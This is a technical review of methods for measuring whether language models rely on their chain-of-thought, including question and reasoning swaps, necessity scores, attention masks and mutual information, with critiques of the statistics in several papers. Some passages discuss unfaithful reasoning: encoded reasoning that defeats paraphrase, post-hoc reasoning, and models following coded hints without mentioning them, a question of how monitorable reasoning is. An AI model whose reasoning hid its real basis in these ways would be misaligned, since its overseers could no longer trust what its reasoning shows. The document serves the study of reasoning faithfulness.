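On math problems, ChatGPT lost most of its accuracy when its reasoning was replaced with reasoning from a different problem, and almost none when only the question changed. GPT-4 lost much less accuracy from the swapped reasoning, but this low indirect effect is not evidence that it could have solved the problems without reasoning. Paul and colleagues read GPT-4's outputs and found that it often labeled the swapped steps as wrong and continued with correct ones, producing a new chain of thought.

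The method can also detect less when a model is nearly guessing, because the model has little accuracy to lose. In a second experiment, mostly on smaller models, no indirect effect on the cause-and-effect questions was above 8.5 points, and Paul and colleagues attributed this to near-random performance.

GPT-4 wrote the reasoning in that second experiment. Paul and colleagues call the effects measured this way "controlled" and reserve "natural" for effects measured with reasoning that the tested model wrote itself. Pearl uses these terms differently. Paul and colleagues' usage explains how later papers can report a "controlled indirect effect", which does not exist in Pearl's terms. The size of the indirect effect can depend heavily on which model wrote the reasoning. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's indirect effect was 15.3 points with its own reasoning and 2.6 with GPT-4's, though on mathematics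 the two figures were close (56.3 and 57.8).

Paul and colleagues also suggest that training on human feedback may weaken a model's reliance on its reasoning. Their best evidence is Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had an indirect effect of 1.4 points and a direct effect of 36.7 on mathematics. Llama-2-7B, which did not have that training, had an indirect effect of 27.5 and a direct effect of 8.5. But only Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model, shows the pattern consistently. ChatGPT and Stable Vicuna were also trained this way, and their indirect effects on mathematics were far larger than their direct effects.

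### Counting changed answers

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two swaps but measures how often the answer changes rather than how accurate it is. Its indirect effect is the share of questions on which the answer changes when reasoning for a different answer, written by DeepSeek-V3.2, replaces the model's own. Its direct effect is the share on which the answer changes when DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrites the question and the reasoning stays the same. If the question influenced the answer only through the reasoning, the direct effect would be zero.

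They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of four sets. On the easy science questions of ARC Easy, Llama-3.1-8B had an indirect effect of 96.2% and a direct effect of 35.8%, but only 4.2% of its answers changed when Wang and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots. The model almost always followed an argument for a different answer, even though it rarely needed one to reach its original answer. As with DeepSeek-R1's scrambled sums, the fact that a text can change the answer does not necessarily mean the model needs that text.

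In the Poseidon example, counting changed answers would put both effects at zero, because "no" remains the more likely answer after either swap alone (at 0.60 and 0.55), even though the two swaps together reverse the answer. But a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 would count as a complete change. Wang and colleagues also sampled answers with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.7. At that setting, two draws from a 0.60/0.40 split would differ about 46% of the time without any swap, and their formulas do not subtract such changes.

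*CASE* mainly aims to make models rely more on their reasoning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on ordinary examples and three kinds of altered examples: the same question with reasoning for a different answer, a question with a misleading cue added ("An MIT professor believes the answer is…"), and reasoning with no question. On the altered examples, they trained the model only on the answer. They then added an attention mask that stops the answer tokens from attending directly to the question.

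With training and the mask combined, the direct effect for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC Easy fell from 35.8% to 0.2%, and the share of answers that changed when dots replaced the reasoning rose from 4.2% to 63.6%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 92.2% to 94.4%. Most of the change came from the mask, which on its own gave a direct effect of 1.8% and a share of changed answers of 61.0%. Training alone gave 23.0% and 7.8%.

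The mask produces much of this improvement by construction. Once the answer tokens can't read the question, swapping it is unlikely to change the answer. If dots then replace the reasoning, the answer tokens can directly read little besides the options, and a random guess among four options would change the answer about 75% of the time. The 63.6% comes from a model whose answer tokens can't read the question, so it doesn't show that the same model without the mask has come to depend on its reasoning. The mask also doesn't completely remove the question's influence, because the reasoning tokens can still read the question and their internal states can carry information about it.

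On StrategyQA, closing the direct route should have lowered the direct effect, but the effect rose. Wang and colleagues hid only 80% of the question from the answer tokens on this dataset, because a model may need to see the statement it is judging to determine whether its reasoning supports "true" or "false". The direct effect went from 38.2% to 48.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.8% to 36.6% for Qwen3-8B. For the fine-tuned Llama model, it rose from 22.6% with none of the question hidden to 65.0% with all of it hidden. The increase was probably due to answers that had become unstable.

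Dots changed 99.8% of the treated Qwen3-8B's answers on StrategyQA, where guessing would change about half. This may reflect the same scoring problem as o4-mini's results in the deletion tests.

Wang and colleagues report a combined score 37% higher on average than the best rival method's across 12 model-dataset pairs. That score includes the indirect effect, and they used the same prompt to generate the misleading reasoning for training and testing. Training alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's indirect effect on StrategyQA from 61.2% to 99.2%, but the model may mainly have learned to follow text in that style.

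### Edits with a known consequence

A count of changed answers includes changes that make no sense given the edit. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) avoided this by choosing tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the answer. In one of their examples, a short program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. With an input of 3, the model should write y = 4 in its trace and answer 8. If the experimenters change the trace to y = 7, a model that works from the trace should answer 14. If it still answers 8, it ignored the edit, and any other number is a mistake.

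They kept the question fixed and edited four kinds of intermediate result: a checklist for grading chemistry answers, yes-or-no findings for checking a claim, a query for looking up facts in a table, and a trace of a running program. The edited text appeared as the start of the model's own reply, and the model had only to add the final answer, which left little room for the kind of rewriting GPT-4 had done. Averaging their results over 12 open-weight models, with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters, gives:

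| Task | Answer fits the model's own intermediate result | Answer fits the edited one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Table lookup | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Program traces | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first column and the last, which they take as a sign that models only appear to use their intermediate results. That gap can never be negative, because the last column requires passing the first column's test and another one. A model that followed 80% of intermediate results, edited or not, would pass both tests 64% of the time if its errors were independent, giving a gap of 16 points even though it treated edited and unedited results alike. Comparing the first two columns is fairer, and shows that models followed edited results clearly less often than unedited ones in fact-checking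 and program tracing, slightly less often in grading, and more often in table lookup.

In program tracing, the answers of Qwen3-235B, the largest model, fitted its own traces 74% of the time but the edited traces only 17% of the time. For Qwen3-1.7B, both figures were 26%. The large model could evidently work out the output directly from the program, so it relied less on the trace. In chemistry grading, where the score is just the number of items ticked, the large model followed its own checklists and the edited ones equally often (83%).

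A low score on edited text can mean that the model ignored the edit or that it failed to work out the consequence. To tell which, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that applied the rule, so the model only had to pass it the intermediate result. In most cases the gap shrank to less than 3 points, and they conclude that much of it came from difficulty with the calculation. But the experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the tool also turns the task into copying, and the model can no longer answer from the question. Somov and colleagues do conclude that the larger Qwen models had been bypassing the program traces.

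A model may also treat an edit as an input error and disregard it. Adding a warning to the prompt that someone might have altered the intermediate result, with an instruction to trust it anyway, raised the share of edits that Qwen3-32B followed in fact-checking from 60% to 84%. The same warning lowered Qwen3-8B's share from 41% to 28%. The first result suggests that Qwen3-32B had been detecting the conflict and relying on the evidence in the question, which is sensible but which the measure counts as a failure.

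Agreement between an answer and the reasoning above it is weak evidence that the answer depends on that reasoning. Somov and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer answers that followed edited text over answers that ignored it. In fact-checking, the model's accuracy then rose from 63% to 92%, and the share of its answers that matched its own findings rose from 72% to 93%. But the share of cases where its answers matched both the original and the edited findings barely changed, going from 31% to 29%.

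Models were also more likely to follow an edit that spoiled a correct intermediate result than one that corrected a wrong result. Somov and colleagues infer that disrupting an answer is easier than repairing it. However, corrections only occurred where the model had already made a mistake, so those cases were probably harder to begin with.

### The choice of the second question

Swapping questions creates pairs of question and reasoning that a model would rarely produce, so the distortions caused by unnatural edited text apply here too. How unnatural the pair is depends on the second question. When Paul and colleagues changed the numbers in a mathematics problem, the old reasoning still read like an attempt at the new problem with some numbers miscopied. Reasoning about Vulcan doesn't address a question about Neptune, so the model has to answer from the question itself, which is measured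 as a direct effect. ChatGPT's direct effect was 1.0 point on mathematics and 9.1 points on StrategyQA, and some of that difference may come from the kind of rewrite rather than from how the model uses its reasoning.

The size of the total effect also depends on the second question. If both questions have the same answer, the total effect may be close to zero even when the model relies completely on its reasoning. A question's direct effect is defined only relative to an alternative question.

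Adding a hint to the same question makes the swap less jarring, because both reasoning texts then address the same problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports natural effects of this kind, measured on probabilities instead of changed answers. With a hint attributed to a professor, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for Llama-3.3-70B on both StrategyQA and OpenBookQA, and for Qwen3-32B on StrategyQA. In several cases it was larger than the direct effect. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was in metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was given as black squares.

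With the metadata hint, Qwen3-32B had a negative indirect effect on both sets of questions, meaning that the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely. A count of changed answers could not have revealed this because it has no sign.

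## Could the model have given the same answer without reasoning?

Swapping one chain of thought for another shows how far an answer follows the text, but the model still has some reasoning to read. To test whether the model needs reasoning at all, the experimenter removes it. The model first reasons and answers as usual, then has to answer the same question immediately, without reasoning, and the experimenter measures how probable the first answer still is. If the model would have given that answer anyway, it didn't need the reasoning.

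The simplest test compares accuracy. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* defines necessity as a model's accuracy with reasoning minus its accuracy when it has to answer immediately. On hints that a model could decode only by multiplying large numbers, the difference was at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8 and between 0.44 and 0.56 for GPT-5.5. This measure requires an answer key, and because it is an average over a type of task, it doesn't show whether the model needed its reasoning for a particular answer.

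### A score for a single answer

Liu and colleagues score each answer by its probability. They sample a chain of thought and an answer, and record the probability of that answer after the chain, p_orig. Then they add an instruction not to produce any thinking and record the probability of the same answer, p_nec:

Necessity = (log p_orig − log p_nec) / −(log p_orig + log p_nec)

The score lies between −1 and 1. It is zero when the answer is equally probable with or without the reasoning, and positive when the reasoning makes the answer more probable.

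Two companion scores replace the chain instead of removing it:

Paraphrasability = (log p_para − log p_orig) / −(log p_para + log p_orig)

Substantivity = (log p_orig − log p_sub) / −(log p_orig + log p_sub)

For p_para, another model rewords the chain, keeping its meaning and length. For p_sub, the experimenters replace the chain with the same number of tokens of reasoning about an unrelated task. For example, a question about binary strings might get reasoning about calendar dates. Paraphrasability reverses the order of its terms so that a higher score is always healthier. The score is about zero if the chain still works after rewording and close to −1 if it stops working.

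Liu and colleagues expect different patterns from healthy reasoning and from three defects:

| Type of reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | positive | about 0 | positive |
| Encoded | positive | negative | positive |
| Internalised | positive | about 0 | about 0 |
| Post-hoc | about 0 | no prediction | no prediction |

With encoded reasoning, the model needs the chain, but rewording it destroys the code. With internalised reasoning, the model computes the answer inside the network while it writes, so it needs some text, but any text will do. With post-hoc reasoning, removing the chain should not change the answer. In tests on models trained to have each defect, the scores mostly moved in the expected direction.

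The table doesn't cover the case where a model settles on its answer a few sentences into a long chain. Liu and colleagues count that as post-hoc reasoning too. But the necessity score will be high because the answer depended on those first sentences, even if the other nine-tenths of the chain had no effect.

Liu and colleagues wrote that only heavily fine-tuned models had shown internalised reasoning, but Brauer and colleagues' filler experiments suggest that ordinary models can reason internally too. A low substantivity score in such a model could therefore be a real finding.

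### What the normalisation does

The surprise of an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability, so the necessity score is the answer's surprise without the reasoning minus its surprise with it, divided by their sum. If the first surprise is r times the second, the score is (r − 1)/(r + 1), which depends only on their ratio and not on the base of the logarithm.

That produces a ranking many readers would not expect. Suppose that removing the reasoning lowers the probability of one answer from 0.99 to 0.90 and the probability of another from 0.50 to 0.05. The figures below come from applying the published formula, not from Liu and colleagues' experiments.

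| Measure | 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.05 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | 0.09 | 0.45 | How much more often does the model give this answer with the reasoning? |
| Log ratio | 0.14 bits | 3.32 bits | By what factor does the reasoning raise the answer's probability? (1.1 and 10) |
| Necessity score | 0.83 | 0.62 | By what factor does removing the reasoning raise the answer's surprise? (10.5 and 4.3) |

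The difference and the log ratio are both larger for the fall from 0.50 to 0.05 than for the fall from 0.99 to 0.90. The necessity score ranks them the other way, even though the model still gives the answer 90% of the time after the fall from 0.99. When an answer is nearly certain, its surprise is about equal to the chance of a different answer. In the fall from 0.99 to 0.90, that chance rises tenfold, from 1% to 10%, and the score reflects this increase.

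Liu and colleagues point out that the score approaches 1 as p_nec approaches zero. It also approaches 1 as p_orig approaches 1, for any fixed p_nec below 1. A model that answers "Canberra" with a probability of 0.9999 after reasoning and 0.99 without it would score 0.98. If the probability were 0.01 after reasoning and 0.0001 without it, a hundredfold fall, the score would be only 0.33.

Paraphrasability has the same problem. If rewording the reasoning lowered the answer's probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the score would be −0.82, which looks like encoded reasoning even though the drop is less than one percentage point.

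Liu and colleagues compare each model with the same model before they trained it to have a defect, rather than applying a fixed cutoff. This removes some differences between models, but a change in p_orig can still change the score. If training raised p_orig from 0.99 to 0.9999 and left p_nec at 0.90, the necessity score would rise from 0.83 to almost 1, even though the model would be just as likely as before to give the same answer without its reasoning.

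The normalisation is useful for comparing answers of different lengths. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so long answers tend to have larger log ratios than short ones. If an answer has 20 tokens instead of one, and each is as probable as the single token was, the log ratio is 20 times as large but the necessity score is unchanged. An advantage of the plain log ratio is that its average over answers sampled after a given chain is the KL divergence between the answer distributions with and without that chain.

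### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines three quantities for any cause and effect. Here the cause is the presence of the reasoning, and the effect is that the model gives a particular answer.

- The probability of necessity applies to runs in which the model reasoned and gave the answer. It is the chance that the model would not have given that answer without the reasoning.
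- The probability of sufficiency applies to runs in which the model did not reason and gave some other answer. It is the chance that reasoning would have produced the answer.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency applies to all runs. It is the chance that the model gives the answer with the reasoning and does not give it without.

Each run happens either with the reasoning or without it, so nobody sees both halves of the comparison, and two probabilities usually only narrow down the result. Take the fall from 0.50 to 0.05. The 5% of runs that produce the answer without reasoning might all be runs that would also produce it with reasoning, in which case the reasoning makes the difference in 45% of runs. Or none of them might be, and then it makes the difference in 50%. Dividing by 0.50, the share of runs with reasoning that give the answer, puts the probability of necessity between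 0.90 and 1. The same method gives the other ranges:

| Probability of | 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.09–0.10 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Sufficiency | 0.90–1.00 | 0.47–0.53 |
| Both | 0.09–0.10 | 0.45–0.50 |

Liu and colleagues' necessity score ranks the two cases in the opposite order from the probability of necessity. It ranks them in the same order as the probability of sufficiency, because both depend on how much of the remaining doubt the reasoning removes. When the model is already likely to give an answer, a high necessity score therefore indicates something closer to sufficiency than to necessity.

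The probability of necessity is at least 1 − p_nec/p_orig. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a doubling of risk as the threshold for legal responsibility, because any larger increase puts the probability of necessity above one half. By that standard, a model more likely than not needed its reasoning if the reasoning more than doubled the probability of the answer.

The lower limit is the exact value if reasoning never stops the model from giving an answer it would otherwise have given. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. Language models can violate it. For example, reasoning lowered accuracy on the HellaSwag questions in Lanham and colleagues' tests. If the model always picks its most probable token, this assumption is unnecessary, because each version of the run has only one outcome and the experimenter can compare the two outcomes directly.

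Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted the three definitions to steps in a chain. They defined the outcome as the correct answer rather than whatever answer the model gave. A chain's sufficiency is the chance that inserting it would turn a wrong answer into the correct one. A step's necessity is the chance that a correct answer would have been wrong if a faulty step had replaced the original and a model had written the rest of the chain from there. The combined probability is the chance that the original chain leads to the correct answer and the altered one doesn't.

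To estimate the combined probability, Yu and colleagues treat a chain as fully sufficient if it leads to the correct answer once. The combined probability is then 1 minus the success rate of the altered chains, so a step scores 0.7 if three of ten altered chains succeed without it. But one success doesn't make a chain fully sufficient. If the original chain led to the correct answer only 60% of the time, the true combined probability could not exceed 0.6.

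The method was designed to shorten chains, and it does that well. One variant cut the average chain for school mathematics from 23.9 steps to 3.0, while accuracy rose from 93.3% to 97.9%. However, QwQ-32B wrote the original chains, and a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the continuations. A step could therefore count as unnecessary because Qwen2.5-72B managed without it, even if QwQ-32B needed it.

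### Two routes to one answer

A model might multiply two eight-digit numbers in writing, then multiply them again in the opposite order as a check. If an experimenter deletes either calculation, the other still supplies the product, so the model gives the same answer with the same confidence. Each calculation therefore has a necessity of zero, even though deleting both would leave the model with no written calculation to use. Such redundancy affects every test that removes one thing at a time.

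Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, describe the effect of deleting a single step as marginal necessity, since it measures only what the step adds to all the others. They look instead for a minimal core, the smallest set of steps that preserves the answer. A chain of 20 steps has more than a million subsets, so they use a shortcut, deleting the least harmful step, then the next, until any further deletion would change the answer. Across six sets of questions, they could remove 46% of steps on average, and the model kept its original answer in 86% of cases. (The procedure should delete a step only when the answer survives, so the other 14% suggests that some of the checks were approximate.)

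A chain can have more than one minimal core. In the multiplication example, either calculation is enough, and the order of deletion determines which one remains. A step's absence from the core therefore doesn't show that the model ignored it.

Chowdhury and Manocha also report that the three most important steps account for 65% of the measured necessity. But they divide each step's effect by the total for its chain, so the top three steps can account for a large share even when deleting any one of them has little effect.

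Chains of thought can be highly redundant. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes an 86-step chain from which a judge, a separate language model, could recover the answer after reading only the first step. The other 85 steps contain further derivations of the same conclusion, from about a dozen angles, and a discussion of whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. By contrast, when the task was a 45-step conversion between number bases, the judge could not recover the answer from any shortened chain. The judge may have solved the first, easier problem by itself, so its success doesn't prove that the model that wrote the chain had the answer after one step.

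In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed a score that can detect a redundant step. They measure how much the answer's probability changes when they alter the numbers in a step and ask for the answer immediately afterwards. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score is the average size of the two changes.

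Suppose that altering the check in the multiplication example has no effect when the original calculation is intact. When the original calculation is wrong, the correct product has a probability of 0.80 with the check intact and 0.10 with it altered. The effects are 0 and 0.70, so the check's average score is 0.35, whereas a deletion test would have given it zero. A step with an effect of 0.35 in both cases would get the same score, so the average alone cannot distinguish a backup from a step that contributes modestly throughout.

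Even by this more generous measure, Zhao and colleagues found that more than 30% of the steps Kimi-K2.6 wrote on mathematics problems scored 0.005 or less. Their score can still fail to detect when the model reaches its answer without using the written steps, because the model still sees the question and may be able to work from that.

### Deleting steps and counting routes

Basu and Chakraborty use the term "reasoning rigidity" for the degree to which an answer stays the same when the steps behind it change. They combine their deletion test with a test of each step on its own:

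score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Necessity here is the share of steps whose deletion changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that recover the answer when the model sees no other step. The score is necessity multiplied by one minus sufficiency. In a chain of six steps, if two change the answer when each is deleted separately and one is enough alone, necessity is 2/6, sufficiency is 1/6, and the score is 0.33 × 0.83 ≈ 0.28.

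Sufficiency is hard to interpret because the model can see the question in both tests. If a model can classify a film review without reasoning, it will usually give the right label after reading the review and one step, even an irrelevant one. GPT-5.4 scored zero on film reviews because deletions changed 0.1% of its answers and single steps recovered 98.2%. It could therefore judge the reviews without most of its reasoning. To find out what a single step contributes, the experimenters would also have to show the model the question with no steps.

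Basu and Chakraborty recognise that redundancy could explain low necessity, and they try to rule it out with a bound. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, each sufficient alone, deleting one step disrupts at most 1/k of the routes, so necessity is at most 1/k. A necessity of 0.1% would then mean that GPT-5.4 has at least 1,000 routes to the sentiment of a film review, which is absurd.

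But the inequality sets a maximum on the number of routes, not a minimum. If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/necessity, so a necessity of 0.1% is consistent with any number of routes up to 1,000, including two. The bound is also too loose. With two independent routes, deleting a step from one leaves the other intact, so the answer doesn't change and necessity is zero rather than one half. Redundancy therefore predicts a necessity close to zero, and the bound gives no reason to reject that explanation.

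Basu and Chakraborty's experiment with invented tasks is more informative. Three models that had seemed to ignore their reasoning steps changed their answers after 3% to 18% of deletions when a review contained one clear cue. That rose to 28% to 35% when the review contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. They conclude that conflicting cues elicit genuine reasoning. A simpler possibility is that conflicting cues make the competing answers almost equally likely, so a small change in the text is enough to change the model's answer.

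They also compare necessity with how much reasoning improves accuracy. When reasoning adds more than 20 percentage points but deleting a step changes the answer no more than 20% of the time, they call the steps scaffolding, meaning that the structure helps but the particular steps are interchangeable. Their main example is Kimi-K2.5, which gained 94 percentage points on school mathematics even though only 1.4% of deletions changed its answer.

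Deleting a calculation from a finished chain leaves the later lines that contain its result, so the model can still find the answer even if it couldn't have written those lines without the calculation. A finding that deleting steps rarely changes the answer therefore doesn't show that the steps are interchangeable.

The 94-point gain is doubtful too. Without reasoning, Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% on film reviews with two possible labels, and 0% under each of three further prompts. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model probably failed to give an answer that the scoring program could recognise. Scores this far below chance suggest a formatting problem, though Basu and Chakraborty take the three further prompts as evidence against one.

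Their broadest claim is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, makes the model depend on its reasoning steps. The evidence comes largely from o4-mini, whose scores show signs of the same fault, and from two models that they call DeepSeek-R1. These are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, without using reinforcement learning on them.

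### Able to do without it, or not using it

A high no-reasoning probability shows that the model can reach the answer without written steps, but not that its answer was independent of those steps when it did write them. The two runs have different inputs, and a model may work out a sum internally when it has to answer immediately but copy the result from its written reasoning when it has some.

The reasoning would then have a necessity near zero even though the answer followed the text. This may have been the case when scrambled steps caused DeepSeek-R1 to add incorrectly. To find out whether a model used its reasoning for a particular answer, an evaluator has to change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

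Even when a model openly reasons about a hint, it may not have needed that reasoning to decode it. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, the rate at which models followed a coded hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30% for any pairing of model and hint type. The paper suggests that training may have entrenched the habit of writing out the decoding. But the experiment doesn't establish whether the written decoding produced the answer, since a model could decode the hint internally and still write out the steps.

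A very low probability of giving the same answer without reasoning is stronger evidence that the reasoning was necessary. Bürger and colleagues count reasoning as necessary only when this probability is below 0.01, which rules out the possibility that the model had the answer before it began to write. However, the no-reasoning run has to be a fair test. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained intensively on one reasoning format may do badly without it simply because the situation is unfamiliar, which would inflate its necessity score.

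## How does information theory measure reliance on reasoning?

Telling a model not to think removes the reasoning, but it also changes the prompt and may put the model in an unfamiliar situation. An attention mask leaves the transcript unchanged and stops the answer tokens from reading the reasoning in it. Jia and colleagues use such masks, together with entropies and gradients, to quantify sufficiency, completeness and necessity.

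### Three answer distributions from one transcript

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between token positions, as *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) pointed out when it proposed attention knockout, a technique for blocking attention. In each layer, the position computing an answer token scores every earlier position, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes in a weighted average of the information at those positions.

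To block a position, the experimenter sets its score to minus infinity before the conversion, which makes its weight zero. The other weights grow in proportion so that they still add up to 100%. If an answer token had 60% of its weight on the prompt, 30% on the reasoning and 10% on the answer so far, blocking the prompt would leave 75% on the reasoning and 25% on the answer so far.

Jia and colleagues' mask-based measures need three passes over one finished transcript:

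1. With nothing blocked, the model produces its usual answer distribution, p(A | P, C).
2. With the prompt blocked, the answer tokens can read only the reasoning and any earlier part of the answer. Call the result m(A | C), where m stands for "masked".
3. With the reasoning blocked instead, they can read only the prompt and any earlier part of the answer, which gives m(A | P).

The two measures are the KL divergences of the usual distribution from each masked one:

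KL-DE = D_KL[ p(A | P, C) ‖ m(A | C) ]

KL-Nec = D_KL[ p(A | P, C) ‖ m(A | P) ]

DE stands for direct effect, although KL-DE compares having the prompt with not having it, whereas Pearl's direct effects compare two prompts. A low KL-DE is supposed to indicate a complete chain, and a high KL-Nec a necessary one. Suppose that a model gives two options probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, that blocking the prompt changes these to 0.60 and 0.40, and that blocking the reasoning changes them to 0.90 and 0.10. Then

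KL-DE = 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.40) ≈ 0.48 bits

KL-Nec = 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.02 bits

This model needed the prompt but could have done almost as well without its reasoning. If both values were close to zero, either the prompt or the reasoning alone would be enough, as when the prompt asks for Australia's capital and the chain names Canberra. A low KL-DE therefore doesn't prove that the answer came from the chain.

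For sufficiency, Jia and colleagues use H(A | C), the entropy of the answer given only the chain. They compute it with a reference model so that the model that wrote the chain isn't also used to measure how informative it is. If the reference model assigned probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 to two options, the entropy would be 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit. A low value is easy to get because a finished chain usually states its answer. Deleting that statement first makes it possible to test whether the steps determine the answer. The entropy also depends only on the reference model's confidence, so it will be low even when the reference model confidently predicts a different answer from the one the original model gave.

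### What a mask leaves behind

A mask must start one position before the answer. A model predicts each token from the position before it, so a mask that starts at the answer won't affect the first answer token. The mask must also cover enough layers, because if the experimenter blocks only one, the answer token can pick up the same information in the next. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) blocked the final two layers of a small model for this reason.

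Even a mask across all layers removes the reasoning more thoroughly than the prompt. The model processes the prompt before it writes any reasoning, so the internal states at the prompt tokens contain no information about the reasoning. Blocking the reasoning (and any marker that closes it) therefore removes it completely. Blocking the prompt still lets the answer tokens read any information about the question in the internal states at the reasoning tokens.

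The internal states at reasoning tokens can hold a lot of information about the answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied the internal states at single tokens of a chain of thought into a run in which the model had to answer the same school mathematics question directly. This could lead the model to the correct answer even when the written chain had gone wrong. A model could therefore have a KL-DE near zero because information from the question reached the answer through these internal states rather than through the words. The distribution m(A | C) therefore doesn't show how the model would answer if it saw only the text of the chain. To find that out, the experimenter would have to delete the prompt and run the model afresh on the chain.

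Masks also put the model in a situation that never occurs in training. *Thought Anchors* used them to measure how each sentence of a chain affects later ones. It blocked all attention to the sentence in every layer and measured the KL divergence between each later token's distributions with and without the block. This method assumes that the block doesn't make the model behave abnormally, so the paper checked the results against resampling, which doesn't need that assumption.

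*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of block. It scores a sentence by its largest average effect on any later part of the reasoning or its average effect on the answer tokens, whichever is greater. This suits a study of how reasoning develops, but reliance concerns only the effect on the answer, and a sentence can score highly without affecting the answer. The effect on the answer can also be large without making the answer less accurate.

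### Ignoring the reasoning and cutting it off

KL-Nec can differ greatly from the conditional mutual information I(A; C | P), although it looks like an estimate of it. Conditional mutual information measures how much knowing the chain C reduces uncertainty about the answer A when the prompt P is already known.

Suppose someone puts the same prompt to a model many times and records the answers but throws away the reasoning. The answers follow the average distribution

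p̄(A | P) = Σ p(c | P) × p(A | P, c)

where the sum runs over every chain c that the model might write. For a given prompt, the mutual information is the average KL divergence from the answer distribution after each chain to this overall average. KL-Nec puts the masked distribution, m(A | P), in its place. To see what that does, split the log ratio for an answer a:

log [p(a | P, C) / m(a | P)] = log [p(a | P, C) / p̄(a | P)] + log [p̄(a | P) / m(a | P)]

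Now average over the chains and answers that the model produces. The left side becomes the average KL-Nec, and the first term on the right becomes the mutual information. The last term doesn't contain C, so it becomes a single KL divergence:

average KL-Nec = I(A; C | P) + D_KL[ p̄(A | P) ‖ m(A | P) ]

The last term is the KL divergence between the model's average answer distribution when it reasons and its answer distribution when it cannot read its reasoning. It is never negative, so the average KL-Nec is at least as large as the mutual information.

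Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, proved a formula of this form for causal graphs in general. They describe the two sides as the difference between ignoring an arrow and cutting it. One of their examples is a vaccine that works badly in old people, who are also keener to have it. Ignoring the vaccine's influence means predicting infections from age alone while people go on choosing as before. Cutting it means handing out the same number of doses at random. (For a language model, their version of the cut would supply reasoning from a randomly chosen prompt, much like the question swaps described earlier, but the algebra is the same for a mask.)

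The table applies the formula to four invented cases, in bits:

| Case | Mutual information | Gap | Average KL-Nec |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product: every chain leads to the same answer, which has a probability of 0.01 with the reasoning masked | 0 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| Australia's capital: every chain leads to Canberra, which has a probability of 0.99 with the reasoning masked | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A coin toss: half the chains pick heads and half tails, the model always follows them, and masking gives 0.50/0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
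| A judgement call: half the chains argue for yes and half for no, the model follows each with a probability of 0.95, and masking gives 0.90 for no | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.45 |

The most important case is the product, which the model almost never gets right without its reasoning. The mutual information is still zero, because the answer is the same whichever chain the model writes. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish this model from one that has memorised the answer. If 1% of the chains led to one particular wrong product instead, the mutual information would rise to only 0.08 bits. Janzing and colleagues give the extreme case of a cause that is an exact copy of another cause. Given the other cause, the copy's conditional mutual information with the effect is zero, however strong its influence. The same would be true of the chain if a model always wrote the same one for the same prompt.

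Mutual information above zero shows that the chain influences the answer, because when the prompt is fixed, only the chain's text can change the answer probabilities between runs. It doesn't show that the model needs the chain. In the coin toss, the model gives whichever answer its chain picked, but it could have picked a side without writing anything first.

### Reasoning that restates the question

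Completeness has a similar problem. In Jia and colleagues' notation, it means I(P; A | C) is close to zero. Suppose half the prompts in a test contain a hint that the answer is B. The model writes the same chain either way, but answers B with a probability of 0.95 with the hint and 0.05 without it. For someone reading only the chain, B and the alternative are equally likely, and seeing the prompt as well reduces their uncertainty about the answer by 0.71 bits. The measure correctly detects an influence that the chain leaves out.

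Now suppose the model copies the prompt, including the hint, at the start of every chain and otherwise behaves as before. Each chain could then have come from only one prompt, so seeing the prompt adds nothing to what the chain already reveals, and I(P; A | C) is zero however the model reaches its answer. A partial copy has the same effect if it identifies the prompt. In a test set of 500 different questions, nearly every chain identifies its question, so the mutual information will be close to zero regardless of how the model behaves.

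KL-DE does not have to vanish in the same way, but it has no exact equivalent of the formula for KL-Nec. That formula works because m(A | P) does not depend on which chain the model wrote, whereas m(A | C) can still vary with the prompt through the internal states at the reasoning tokens. If those states carried the hint to the answer in the first version of the example, KL-DE could be close to zero while I(P; A | C) was 0.71 bits.

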